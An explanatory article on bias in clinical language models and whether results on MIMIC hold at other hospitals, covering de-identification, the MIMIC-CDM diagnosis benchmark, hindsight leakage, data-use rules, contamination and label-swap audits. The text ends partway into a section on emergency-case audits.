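# Bias in clinical language models and whether medical AI results hold across hospitals and data sources

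## Clinical language models, their test data, and the meaning of bias and replication

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write responses to text, and some can also take images as input. A clinical language model is any large language model that people use on clinical text or for clinical decisions. Many studies in this field test general products, such as OpenAI's GPT models, while others test models with extra training on medical text.

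Clinical language models can help with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The *MIMIC-IV-Ext Triage Instruction Corpus* (2025) contains 9,629 emergency cases for training models to place patients on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-step scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Models can suggest a diagnosis from symptoms and test results, summarize a hospital stay of several days for the next doctor, or draft the report on an X-ray. Researchers have also used models to predict patients' outcomes and to rewrite radiology reports in simpler words.

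Testing whether a clinical language model is biased, or whether its results hold at other hospitals, requires real patient records that include clinicians' notes and patient outcomes. Hospitals seldom release such records because of privacy, so much of the testing relies on a few datasets that outsiders can access, the most important of which is MIMIC.

### MIMIC

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a family of de-identified datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) prepares the records and distributes them through PhysioNet, an online repository that hosts over 400 biomedical datasets, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*. MIMIC is a single-centre dataset, meaning that all its patients come from one hospital. Khaled, Sabir and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging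 MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health*, say it has grown to cover several facilities, but the papers that introduced the datasets name only the Boston hospital as the source of patients.

Five MIMIC datasets matter here. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) released records from the hospital's intensive care units, including the progress notes that staff wrote during the stay. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), currently at version 3.1, also includes emergency patients. Its companion set *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains the longer written documents (discharge summaries and radiology reports). Another companion, *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), covers emergency visits, with vital signs at triage, the patient's complaint in a few words and the urgency level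 that staff assigned. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) pairs chest X-rays with the reports that radiologists wrote at the time.

| Dataset | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 2001–2012 | 38,597 adults, 49,785 hospital admissions, 53,423 intensive care stays; also 7,870 newborns |
| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | 2008–2022 | 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital admissions, 94,458 intensive care stays |
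| MIMIC-IV-Note | 2008–2019 | 331,794 discharge summaries, 2,321,355 radiology reports |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 2011–2019 | about 425,000 emergency visits |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2011–2016 | 377,110 images in 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients |

The choice of dataset changes the kind of patient in a model's data. Everyone in MIMIC-III needed intensive care, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death. In MIMIC-IV, 141,175 of the 364,627 patients (39%) came to the emergency department but were never admitted to the hospital.

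Access is free, but a researcher must register with PhysioNet, prove their identity, complete a course on research with human participants and sign a data use agreement, which sets out who may use a dataset and which software may process it. The agreement forbids trying to identify patients or sharing access. The ban on sharing matters for language models because typing a patient's note into a commercial chatbot sends the note to another company. In a September 2025 notice, reproduced in its *Latest News* (2026), PhysioNet strongly recommended models that run on the researcher's own machines. It allowed cloud services only if the researcher can verify that the company doesn't keep the data, train models on it or let employees look at it. Since July 2025 PhysioNet has also blocked certain datasets for users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to comply with a US Department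 of Justice rule, and in June 2026 it warned applicants of significant delays. A second team that wants to check a MIMIC result may therefore have to wait for access or be unable to get it.

Even so, researchers working on language have had few other datasets to use. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, list other public intensive care datasets, one covering 208 US hospitals and others from single hospitals in Amsterdam, Bern and Zhejiang. They note that most such datasets contain measurements but no free text or images. MIMIC-IV-ED was the only public emergency care dataset until *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department* appeared, according to the latter's description.

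*CXR-LLaVA*, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, got all its examples of how radiologists word reports from one hospital in Boston. Its developers gathered 592,580 frontal X-rays from public datasets in several countries, but only the 217,699 from that hospital's MIMIC dataset came with written reports. The rest carried labels such as "abnormal" or the name of a finding.

### De-identification on an invented note

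De-identification means removing or altering names, dates, places and other details that could identify a patient. MIMIC follows the "Safe Harbor" method in US health privacy law (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA), which names 18 kinds of identifier. Among them, as Diné College's *List of Identifying Information* (2024) sets out, are names, telephone numbers, every place smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, and every age over 89. Take an invented discharge summary:

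> Ellen Marsh is a 93-year-old woman from Quincy who came in on 14 January 2014 with two days of fever and cough. Dr. Rose started ceftriaxone 1 g daily. The fever had gone by 16 January.
>
> Social History: retired teacher, widowed, lives alone.
>
> Discharge Instructions: call the clinic on 617-555-0142 if the fever returns.

The MIMIC team runs two programs over such a text. One works by rules, looking words up in dictionaries and matching patterns such as telephone numbers; the other is a neural network that learned to recognise identifiers. If either program flags a word, three underscores take its place. The team also deletes the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections outright, on the grounds that they carry a higher risk of re-identification and mostly hold social and logistical details. What a researcher receives looks like this:

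> ___ is a ___ year old woman from ___ who came in on ___ with two days of fever and cough. Dr. ___ started ceftriaxone 1 g daily. The fever had gone by ___.

Software that removes identifying details from medical records can miss a doctor's name that is also an English word. To check an earlier, rule-based program on chest X-ray reports, Johnson and colleagues marked up 2,238 reports by hand and found 9,778 identifying words or numbers. The program had missed eight of them: three clinicians' names that are also English words, including Rose, one misspelled name, two dates with typing errors and two sets of initials. The team then removed all eight by hand.

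The team treats dates differently in the tables that accompany the notes, because researchers need to know when events happened relative to each other. It shifts all of a patient's dates by the same randomly chosen amount. Marsh's admission on 14 January 2014 might become 3 June 2151, and her discharge on 18 January would then become 7 June. This preserves the four days between them, as well as the hours between one blood test and the next. The shift differs between patients, so two people with admissions in 2151 may have come to the hospital years apart. MIMIC-IV restores some of the lost information by giving a three-year range for the real date, which for Marsh's 2151 admission would be 2014–2016. The shift kept the day of the week and the approximate season in MIMIC-III, but it removes both in MIMIC-CXR, so a January pneumonia can appear there with a June date.

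Very high ages need special handling because so few people reach them that an exact age could help identify a patient. MIMIC-IV records the age of everyone over 89 as 91. MIMIC-III instead shifts these patients' dates of birth, which makes them appear to be more than 300 years old and will badly distort average ages if the analyst doesn't know about it.

The records still contain symptoms, drugs, doses, test results and diagnoses. Researchers can use them to study bias because they also include the patient's sex, and MIMIC-IV-ED has a column for race. Experiments are needed to determine whether the blanks and missing sections change a model's answers.

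### Three meanings of bias

Writers on clinical language models use the word "bias" for three different things, and a model can be free of one while showing another.

One kind of bias is unequal accuracy between groups. Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 pneumonias in men and 80 of 100 in women. It then misses twice as many in women, even if no one can find a case where it treated a woman differently from an otherwise identical man. To measure this bias, researchers need enough patients in each group and a human-written report, diagnosis or label to score the output against. Researchers often skip this comparison. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviewed ten studies on a dataset from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, and none had reported results by demographic group.

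Bias can also mean different decisions for otherwise identical cases. In a label-swap audit, the researcher gives the model the same case twice, changing only the patient's race, sex or age, and checks whether the decision changes, which requires no reference answer. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model's tendency to prescribe opioids varies with the patient's ethnicity, gender and age. But a changed decision is not always a fault, because age and sex affect the odds of many diseases. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), describes a study by Andreadis and colleagues in which GPT-4 showed no significant racial bias in diagnosis but recommended urgent care more often to older people. Whether that is bias or sound medicine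 depends on the complaint, so counting changed answers is not enough to tell which it is.

The last meaning of bias is a sample that does not represent other patients. MIMIC's patients all came to one Boston hospital, through its emergency department or an intensive care unit. Combining the datasets narrows the group further. A study that needs an X-ray for each patient can include only people who came through the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and Johnson and colleagues warn about this selection effect. They also caution users of the emergency department dataset about implicit biases from local ways of collecting data and about treatments that were not clearly documented.

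Mixing these meanings makes headline figures hard to interpret. Omar and colleagues found 24 peer-reviewed studies up to July 2024 and reported that 22 of them (91.7%) had identified bias. They defined bias as any systematic difference in a model's output associated with gender, race, age or a similar trait. That definition can cover both unequal accuracy and different decisions, but not whether the sample was representative. The 24 studies also include work on recommendation letters, student advising and computer-generated pictures. The count of 22 looks too high, because the review's summary table lists four studies with no significant bias or only minimal bias. The reviewers add that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. The 91.7% figure therefore does not estimate how often a clinical language model makes a biased decision about a patient.

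### Reproduction, replication and external validation

Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data and getting the same result. Replication means asking the same question with new data and getting a consistent result. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital whose data were not used to develop it. A replication may use a different model because it tests a finding, whereas external validation tests a particular model, which must stay unchanged.

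MIMIC serves reproduction well. Any approved researcher can download the same files, and PhysioNet's licence obliges users to put the code behind their publications in an open repository. (Habits elsewhere are worse: of the ten studies on the Zhejiang children's data, two had released any code.)

Finding the same result in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV does not show that it holds at other hospitals, because both datasets come from the same hospital. Some of the patients may also be the same, since the datasets overlap in the years 2008–2012. MIMIC-IV uses new patient numbers, so researchers cannot match them to see who appears in both. Johnson and colleagues published a subset of MIMIC-III that leaves out the shared patients, which prevents double counting, but its records still come only from Boston. The MIMIC team also withheld 15,748 patients from MIMIC-IV as a private test set. Using this set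 would test a model on new patients, but it would not be external validation, because they come from the same hospital.

In an invented example, a team uses a language model to decide from written chest X-ray reports whether patients have pneumonia. Chest X-ray reports in Boston typically have four sections, and the last, the "impression", gives the radiologist's conclusion. The model relies on that section and classifies 94 of 100 reports correctly. A second team downloads the same reports, runs the same code with the same settings and also gets 94 right.

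At another hospital, radiologists write each report as a single paragraph. They describe "consolidation at the right base", a patch of lung filled with fluid or pus, and leave the treating doctor to diagnose pneumonia. Without a conclusion to use, the model gets 71 of 100 right. Neither Boston team made a mistake, and a third run on the Boston reports would have given 94 again. Testing the model on another 100,000 Boston reports would have given a more precise estimate of its accuracy there, but would not have shown how accurate it was at the other hospital.

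## Benchmarks built from one hospital's de-identified records

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers that anyone can use to score a model. To build one for diagnosis, researchers take the record of a finished hospital stay, hide the diagnosis and have the model work towards it. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues built such a benchmark, MIMIC-CDM (for "clinical decision making"), from 2,400 MIMIC patients who came to the Boston emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Several later teams have reused its cases, which makes it possible to see how much a score depends on the model, the scoring rules and the hospital.

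### How MIMIC-CDM works

Each patient had one of four conditions: 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 had pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas), and 257 had diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon). The team chose these conditions because abdominal pain accounts for about a tenth of emergency visits and standard tests can distinguish them.

The team used diagnosis codes in the hospital's tables to find patients with one of the four conditions, then read the diagnosis in each discharge summary and kept a patient only if the condition was listed first. It excluded anyone who had two of the four conditions. It also excluded patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had come from another hospital already diagnosed. Patients with no recorded physical examination, laboratory test or abdominal scan were excluded as well.

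A discharge summary reveals the diagnosis in many places, so the team gave the model only the history of present illness, which describes how the symptoms began and developed, and the physical examination. From each radiology report, it kept the "findings" and removed the conclusion, where the radiologist often names the disease. It replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with three underscores, the mark MIMIC uses for removed names. When a patient had the same blood test several times, the team kept only the first result, to reflect the patient's state before treatment.

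The model starts each case with only the patient's history. In an example from Hager and colleagues, a patient has had four days of upper abdominal pain that started after a heavy dinner. The model writes out its reasoning and requests a physical examination, and a program returns the findings from the patient's record. The model then requests a blood count and amylase, an enzyme from the pancreas. The amylase is high, and the model diagnoses pancreatitis and proposes a treatment. If a model requests a test that the patient never had, the program returns a message that the result is unavailable and prompts for another action.

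A second version, MIMIC-CDM-FI (for "full information"), gives the model the history, examination, relevant laboratory results and all abdominal imaging at once, and the model only has to make a diagnosis.

A program scores each diagnosis by searching the model's answer for the name of the condition or an accepted synonym. If the model lists several diagnoses, only the first counts. Meditron, a model with extra medical training, answered "gallstones" for most of the cholecystitis patients and got no credit, because gallstones can be present without gallbladder inflammation.

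The team averaged the accuracy figures for the four conditions, so the 257 diverticulitis patients count as much as the 957 with appendicitis. Llama 2 Chat, a general model from Meta, recognised 74.6% of appendicitis cases but only 34% to 39% of cases of the other three conditions when it had to request its own tests. Its average was 45.5%, but would have been 51.3% if every patient had counted equally.

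Treatment scores are based on both published guidelines and the care patients received in Boston. The guidelines supplied a list of treatments for each condition. The team expected the model to recommend some of these for every patient, such as antibiotics for appendicitis, but an operation only if the patient had actually had one. It scored only the patients whom the model had diagnosed correctly. Of the 957 people with appendicitis, 808 had their appendix removed. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed 603 of those 808 correctly and recommended the operation for 97.5% of the 603. It recommended antibiotics for only 8.5% of the appendicitis patients it had diagnosed correctly. The figures for rarer operations are based on very few people. Of the 39 diverticulitis patients who had part of the colon removed, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed nine correctly and recommended the operation for two.

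### Results in 2024 and in 2026

Hager and colleagues compared five models with four hospital doctors on 80 of the full-information cases, 20 for each condition. Three of the doctors worked in Munich and had two to four years of experience. The fourth worked in Delaware and had 29 years of experience. The team mixed in 20 patients with other problems, such as a hernia or a urinary tract infection, so that the doctors would not notice that the scored cases covered only four diseases. The team left these 20 patients out of the scores.

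The doctors averaged 89% and the models between 64% and 73%. The German doctors averaged 87.5% and the one American doctor scored 92.5%, a difference of four patients in 80. Hager and colleagues suggest experience, language and national guidelines as possible reasons, but these can't be separated with only one American doctor. The team ran each model 20 times on the 80 cases, which gives a firm estimate of how each model does on those patients but doesn't add patients or doctors. The team says that more of both would give a more nuanced picture.

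Accuracy fell further when the models had to gather information themselves. Across all 2,400 patients, the three models that could follow the instructions lost 11 to 13 percentage points. They often skipped steps that the guidelines require. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 63.9% of patients. OASST, the best of the three, requested pancreatic enzymes for 56.5% of the pancreatitis patients.

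Giving a model more information could also lower its accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 points higher when it was given only the history and the imaging reports than when it was given everything. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

All five models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so their scores are out of date. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026), which Hager and Jungmann co-wrote, tested much newer models on the full-information task.

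| Model | Tested in | All information supplied | Model requests tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion parameters) | 2024 | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| WizardLM (70 billion) | 2024 | 65.1% | 53.9% |
| OASST (70 billion) | 2024 | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3.5 (2 billion) | 2026 | 82.0% | – |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 2026 | 86.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 88.7% | – |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion) | 2026 | 90.4% | – |

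A 2026 model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count roughly measures a model's size) beat every 2024 model with 70 billion. The best scores now match the doctors' 89%, so the finding that language models diagnose these patients much worse than doctors no longer describes current models. It is harder to tell whether models have overtaken doctors. The doctors saw 80 patients, and their average gave each condition equal weight. The 2026 figures appear to count every patient equally, which favours models that do well on appendicitis, the largest group and the easiest for the older models.

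For the original benchmark, the researchers wrote search patterns to cut the relevant passages out of each discharge summary, which took a great deal of work and produced blocks of raw text. The 2026 team drew its cases from tables instead. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* uses fixed rules and language models to turn 300,720 MIMIC discharge summaries into tables with separate entries for details such as allergies, earlier illnesses, drugs and examination findings. Three doctors checked 171 cases for each section that a language model had helped to extract and found between 92.2% and 99.8% of the entries correct. When the team rebuilt the full-information cases from these tables, every model scored at least as well as on the original text.

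The tables also made possible a larger benchmark of 10,000 patients with 19 conditions, including pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism. The models request tests one at a time and must be specific, such as by asking for an abdominal examination or a troponin test. The larger models scored 82% to 88%, and the small Qwen3.5 scored only 51.3%. These figures can't fill the gaps in the table's last column because the patients differ and the new benchmark gives the model a list of the 19 possible diagnoses, while Hager and colleagues gave no list.

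The 2026 benchmark also weakens Hager and colleagues' view that skipped tests partly explain wrong diagnoses. With its reasoning set to high, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite obtained every recommended kind of laboratory result for 47.1% of pancreatitis patients, down from 78.7% with minimal reasoning. Yet its accuracy over all 19 conditions rose from 81.9% to 84.2%. Following a guideline's list of tests and finding the right diagnosis are separate skills, at least for patients whose other results are available on request.

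Other teams have used the same patients for different tasks. *BRIDGE* (2025), a collection of clinical text tasks, has the model pick one of the four diagnoses. Always picking appendicitis would be right for 39.9% of the 2,400 patients, and the format rules out answers like Meditron's "gallstones". *MedGuideX* (2026) uses 1,000 of the full-information cases and has a second language model judge the answers, accepting synonyms, abbreviations and wording that is equally specific clinically. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses all 2,400 cases to study groups of models that divide up the work. A MIMIC-CDM score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

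### What belongs to the hospital

Every patient in these studies came to the same emergency department, and the hospital's habits affect the scores in several ways.

The hospital's practices affect the benchmark most directly by limiting which tests are available. A model can "order" a test only if a Boston doctor ordered it for that patient. The 2,400 records contain 1,836 reports of abdominal CT scans and 1,325 of abdominal ultrasounds, and *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) points out that not every patient had every test. If a model orders an ultrasound first, as doctors at another hospital might, but the Boston doctor went straight to CT, the model is told that the ultrasound is unavailable and loses a step, even though the request was sensible.

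Hager and colleagues reply that the record holds everything the doctors needed to reach the diagnosis, and that a useful model should cope when a scanner is out of service. Both points are fair, but the benchmark still rewards a model for requesting the same tests as the Boston doctors. It also leaves out patients whom doctors diagnosed without a scan.

Treatment scoring also depends on local practice. The benchmark scores a recommendation for an operation only if the patient had that operation, so it does not penalise a model for recommending surgery to one of the 149 appendicitis patients who kept their appendix. At a hospital that treats more appendicitis patients with antibiotics alone, the same answers would produce different scores, even if the patients were equally ill.

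Hager and colleagues say they used only American guidelines, but three of the four they cite come from the World Society of Emergency Surgery, an international body. The fourth, for diverticulitis, comes from an American society. The expected lists of tests and drugs may therefore be more applicable outside the United States than the record of who had which operation.

The language of the notes is also local. They are in English and full of abbreviations, some of which the Munich doctors did not know, so the team spelled them out for the German readers. The models did worse with the spelled-out text than with the abbreviations, although the medical content was the same. Only the reporting convention had changed, meaning a hospital's or clinician's habits of wording, detail and layout. Notes from a hospital with different habits could well lower scores too.

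MIMIC-CDM covers only four conditions, but emergency departments also see patients whose abdominal pain comes from a kidney stone or a bowel obstruction, or whose doctors never find a cause. Researchers can use the dataset to measure how often a model recognises appendicitis in people who have it, but they can measure how often it wrongly diagnoses appendicitis only among patients with the other three conditions. The team therefore avoided measures that depend on false positives.

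Hager and colleagues describe both the data and the models as biased toward the USA. They write that whether the results apply to other languages, or to countries with different guidelines, "is unknown and needs to be explored in future work". Researchers have since tested a Chinese cohort in the MIMIC-CDM format. Hager and colleagues' caution is about other countries, but the supply of tests and the style of the notes can also differ between two hospitals in the same city.

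Researchers sometimes repeat a finding within MIMIC, which doesn't test whether it holds at other hospitals. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models at several points during a stay in intensive care how likely the patient was to need a ventilator. Showing a model its own previous estimate made the next one worse in 46.2% of cases and better in 30.3%. When they repeated the test on a second group of patients, this time predicting who would need drugs to raise their blood pressure, the figures were 46.7% and 28.8%. Because the two medical questions are quite different, the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one task. But both groups came from MIMIC-IV, and Zeng and Zhang say that other institutions remain to be tested.

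### Hindsight in the case text

Doctors write discharge summaries when they already know the diagnosis, and this knowledge affects which symptoms they include in the history and how they describe them. If a benchmark takes its opening text from the summary, the case may be easier for a model than it would have been for a doctor seeing the patient on arrival.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tried to measure this. They assembled 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, covering the 50 most common groups of diagnoses except injuries and mental disorders. For 1,053 of the patients, they prepared several versions of the same case. One contained only information recorded at triage, such as the main complaint and vital signs, and facts from before the visit, such as allergies and past illnesses. Another was the history from the discharge summary.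 A third was a short summary of the kind that benchmark builders have a language model write, with any text that revealed the diagnosis removed.

Four language models then ranked the 50 groups for each version. On average, they ranked the correct group first for 25.4% of patients with the triage version, 39.7% with the benchmark summary and 45.3% with the discharge history. The team wrote down a rule for success in advance and repeated the test on 1,091 other patients, where the averages were 25.0%, 36.2% and 43.1%.

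Those low percentages don't show how well a model practises medicine, since choosing among 50 groups from a few lines of text is hard for anyone. The important result is the gap between versions, and Zhu and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for it. Rewriting the triage version as a flowing narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gap as wide as before. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena" (black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut) and "flatus", which comes up when doctors suspect a blocked bowel. Rewording the instruction did shrink the gap, to 10.0 points for the summary and 7.1 for the discharge history.

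It is unclear how much of the gap comes from hindsight. A doctor who asks a new patient about black stools would learn of them within minutes, long before any diagnosis. MIMIC doesn't include the note the emergency doctor wrote on first meeting the patient, so the triage version lacks facts the doctor could have learned by asking. Zhu and colleagues therefore call their gap an upper bound. Researchers could answer this question with data from a hospital that released both its admission notes and its discharge summaries.

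Some benchmarks use a language model to invent results for tests that a patient never had. That model often knows the diagnosis, so the invented results could reveal it. The team also found that telling the model the diagnosis made the invented laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing. MIMIC-CDM avoids this problem because it returns only real results.

MIMIC-CDM's histories, however, come from discharge summaries, and its main protection is to remove patients whose history names the disease and to blank out the name elsewhere. The audit suggests that this isn't enough, though it didn't test MIMIC-CDM itself, whose four conditions and shorter text could make the effect larger or smaller. Schwethelm and colleagues found reassuring evidence about one possible leak. The *MIMIC-Note-Extract* tables separate admission and discharge examinations, so they could leave out findings that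 doctors recorded only after they knew the diagnosis, and accuracy did not fall when they did.

Hindsight seems to change models' scores more than their ranking. Zhu and colleagues also had six models request tests before diagnosing. All six scored higher when they started from the discharge history, by 12.5 points on average. The benchmark summary raised scores by 7.2 points but barely changed the models' order. Saying "model A diagnoses these patients better than model B" is therefore safer than saying "model A is right 88% of the time".

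### What de-identification removes and what it leaves

Schwethelm and colleagues found that the programs that remove names and dates from MIMIC notes had also removed clinical terms and parts of section headings. A heading that reads "Discharge ___" could introduce the patient's condition at discharge or where the patient went next. The order of the sections usually showed which was meant, but the team had to sort 5,461 headings by hand.

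The notes keep phrases such as "three years ago" and "since yesterday" but not dates or clock times. A model that reads only the text may be unable to determine whether a fever came before or after an operation. The accompanying tables preserve the intervals between blood tests, which is one reason the 2026 team took laboratory values from the tables and ignored those in the text.

Removing place names can also remove useful clinical information. A doctor who reads that a patient with a rash has just been hiking on Cape Cod may think of Lyme disease, which ticks spread there, but the released note leaves the place blank. A model's accuracy could therefore be lower on MIMIC than on the hospital's own notes. Measuring the difference would require the original notes, which outsiders cannot get.

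The blank left by a hidden diagnosis can also help a model predict it. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple program to predict the diagnosis from the words in a benchmark summary. When they replaced diagnosis words with a placeholder, its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5% because the placeholder showed where a diagnosis had been. Accuracy did not rise when they deleted the words outright. MIMIC-CDM marks hidden diagnoses with underscores, which MIMIC also uses for names and dates. This makes the hint weaker, but a reader can still infer that a blank straight after "consistent with acute" probably hides a diagnosis.

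For research on bias, what de-identification leaves in the notes matters more than what it removes. Hager and colleagues write that their models had no access to a patient's age, sex or race because the reports were de-identified. De-identification does remove exact ages, but sex is not on HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so words such as "woman" and "she" can stay in the text.

Clinical notes can reveal a patient's race even when they don't mention it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit references to race from clinical notes and trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The models could do this, but human experts reading the same notes could not. In a simulation, models that learned treatment decisions from such notes still reproduced existing racial bias in those decisions, so removing explicit references to race does not guarantee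 that a model will treat patients equally.

The result also matters for measuring bias. When researchers change only the stated race in a real note, they leave every other trace of the patient's race in place, so the stated race may conflict with the rest of the note.

### Data use agreements and the choice of models

The title of Hager and colleagues' paper refers to large language models in general, but a contract narrowed the choice to one family. Because of the ban on sharing MIMIC data, the team concluded that it could use only models that it could download and run on its own machines, which ruled out ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM. (Google's model was out of reach anyway, since the team's repeated requests for access failed.)

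The MIMIC-CDM tests therefore left out GPT-4, the strongest model of the time. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 90.2% and the largest Llama 2 model 58.4%. Exam scores are a weak guide to work with real patients, as the MIMIC-CDM results showed, but a gap this large makes it risky to apply the 2024 findings to every model of that year.

The rules may have allowed more than the team tried. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), the notice that the paper cites, forbids sending records to ChatGPT or through OpenAI's own interface. But it suggests Microsoft's Azure service for researchers who want to use GPT models, provided they opt out of human review. The notice first appeared in April 2023 but now lists Google's Gemini, which did not exist then, so PhysioNet has edited it since. It is unclear whether the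 Azure option was available when the team planned its tests.

Under PhysioNet's current terms, set out in *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (September 2025), users should run models locally where possible and use cloud services only with verified privacy safeguards. PhysioNet warns that even a service that advertises "zero data retention" may not meet these terms because of its internal logs and temporary copies, and it endorses no provider.

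Research teams have made different choices under the same terms. Schwethelm and colleagues sent discharge summaries to Gemini models through Google Cloud, with data retention switched off. Zhu and colleagues ran every model on their own server and list the absence of commercial models as a limitation. Zeng and Zhang tested eight open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Many results on MIMIC therefore come from small and medium-sized open models, and they may not hold for the larger commercial ones.

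### Has the test data reached the training data?

A model trained on the MIMIC notes could recall a diagnosis instead of inferring it. Its score would then be a poor measure of how well it diagnoses new patients, at Beth Israel Deaconess or elsewhere.

Hager and colleagues avoided ChatGPT partly because its training data may have included MIMIC notes. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' conversations, and some users may have pasted in notes without knowing that MIMIC's data use agreement forbade it. The team considered Llama 2 safer because Meta says it used only publicly available online data, and MIMIC requires registration. This reasoning is sensible, but the team did not measure whether either model had been trained on the notes. Copies of restricted data can end up on the open web, and the companies behind most leading models publish little about their training data.

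Zhu and colleagues ran one small check for memorisation using DiagGym, a language model that its developers trained on MIMIC-IV to generate realistic test results. If DiagGym had memorised patients, its output should be more revealing for patients in its training data than for others. On 225 cases that the developers had held back from training, the generated laboratory results carried 70% of the diagnostic information in real results. The figure was 72% for the team's own cases, some of which DiagGym may have seen, so the comparison shows no sign of memorisation. However, the two sets contained different patients, and a model that generates laboratory values differs greatly from a chatbot that names a disease.

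MIMIC-CDM has been available for download since 2024, so models from 2026 may have been trained on its cases or discussions of them. Such leakage is not the most likely cause of the rise in scores from about 65% to about 90%, because the rise is large, consistent across companies, and in line with the general progress of language models. But the new benchmark with 19 conditions can't rule leakage out, because its patients come from the same released notes.

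The private test set that the MIMIC team withheld from MIMIC-IV would allow a better check for memorisation. If a model scored clearly higher on the public patients than on comparable private ones from the same hospital, memorisation would be the likely explanation. Records from a second hospital that has never released any would also be free of leakage, but a lower score there could have other causes, such as differences in patients or writing style.

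### The case for a single public dataset

Despite these limits, researchers have good reason to keep using one hospital's records. Hager and colleagues published their cases, code and exact model settings, and their experiments give the same output every time, apart from the comparison with the doctors. An approved researcher can check any number in the paper. Few hospitals could allow that with their own records, so readers of a study on private data usually have to trust the researchers' account of how they selected patients and scored answers.

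Much of the criticism in this area was possible only because the data are open. Zhu and colleagues could measure hindsight because they had both the triage records and the discharge summaries. Schwethelm and colleagues could remove findings that came after the diagnosis and check whether scores changed. In a private benchmark, the same flaws could have gone unnoticed for years.

A fixed set of patients also lets researchers compare models released at different times. If one team had tested Llama 2 in Boston and another had tested Qwen3.6 in Munich, nobody could tell whether the newer model was better or the Munich patients were easier to diagnose. Because both models were tested on the same 2,400 patients, most of the difference between 58.8% and 90.4% must come from the models, though a few percentage points are in doubt because of how each team averaged its results.

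## Audits that change only the patient's description

Benchmarks such as MIMIC-CDM measure how often a model is right. A model can be right equally often for two groups and still treat them differently, so researchers who study bias often use label-swap audits, which change only a detail such as race or sex in the patient's description.

### One case written twice

Take an invented emergency case:

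> A 58-year-old Black woman presents with two hours of chest tightness. Heart rate 96, blood pressure 142/88, oxygen saturation 97%, pain 6 out of 10.

A researcher asks a model to assign an Emergency Severity Index level to two patient descriptions that are identical except that the first says "Black" and the second says "White." The model puts the first patient at level 2 and the second at level 3, which is less urgent. One pair of answers can't show whether the word changed the level or the model would have varied between the two levels anyway. The researcher needs many cases and, ideally, a measure of how often the answer changes when the text stays the same (the instability floor).

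Audits summarise such results by the flip rate, which is the share of cases where the decision changes, and by the average gap between the two versions. Suppose the decision changes in 8 of 100 cases, always by one level, and the Black version is the more urgent one in six of them. The flip rate is 8%, but the average gap is only 0.04 levels because the two changes in the other direction cancel out two of the six. Random variation in the model's answers raises the flip rate, but it should make each version the more urgent one about equally often. A lopsided split between the two directions is therefore better evidence of bias than a high flip rate.

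This audit design predates language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that, when résumés were otherwise identical, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names more often than those with Black-sounding names. Zack and colleagues applied the design to GPT-4 in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024), which many later audits cite. They found that changing only a patient's race or gender could alter the diagnoses and treatments the model suggested.

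### Emergency cases

The largest audit came from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Mahmud Omar, the audit's lead author, also led the systematic review of 24 studies. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. One version had no label, and the other 31 described the patient by traits such as race, income, housing or sexual orientation. TechTarget reported that half of the cases were real and half synthetic.

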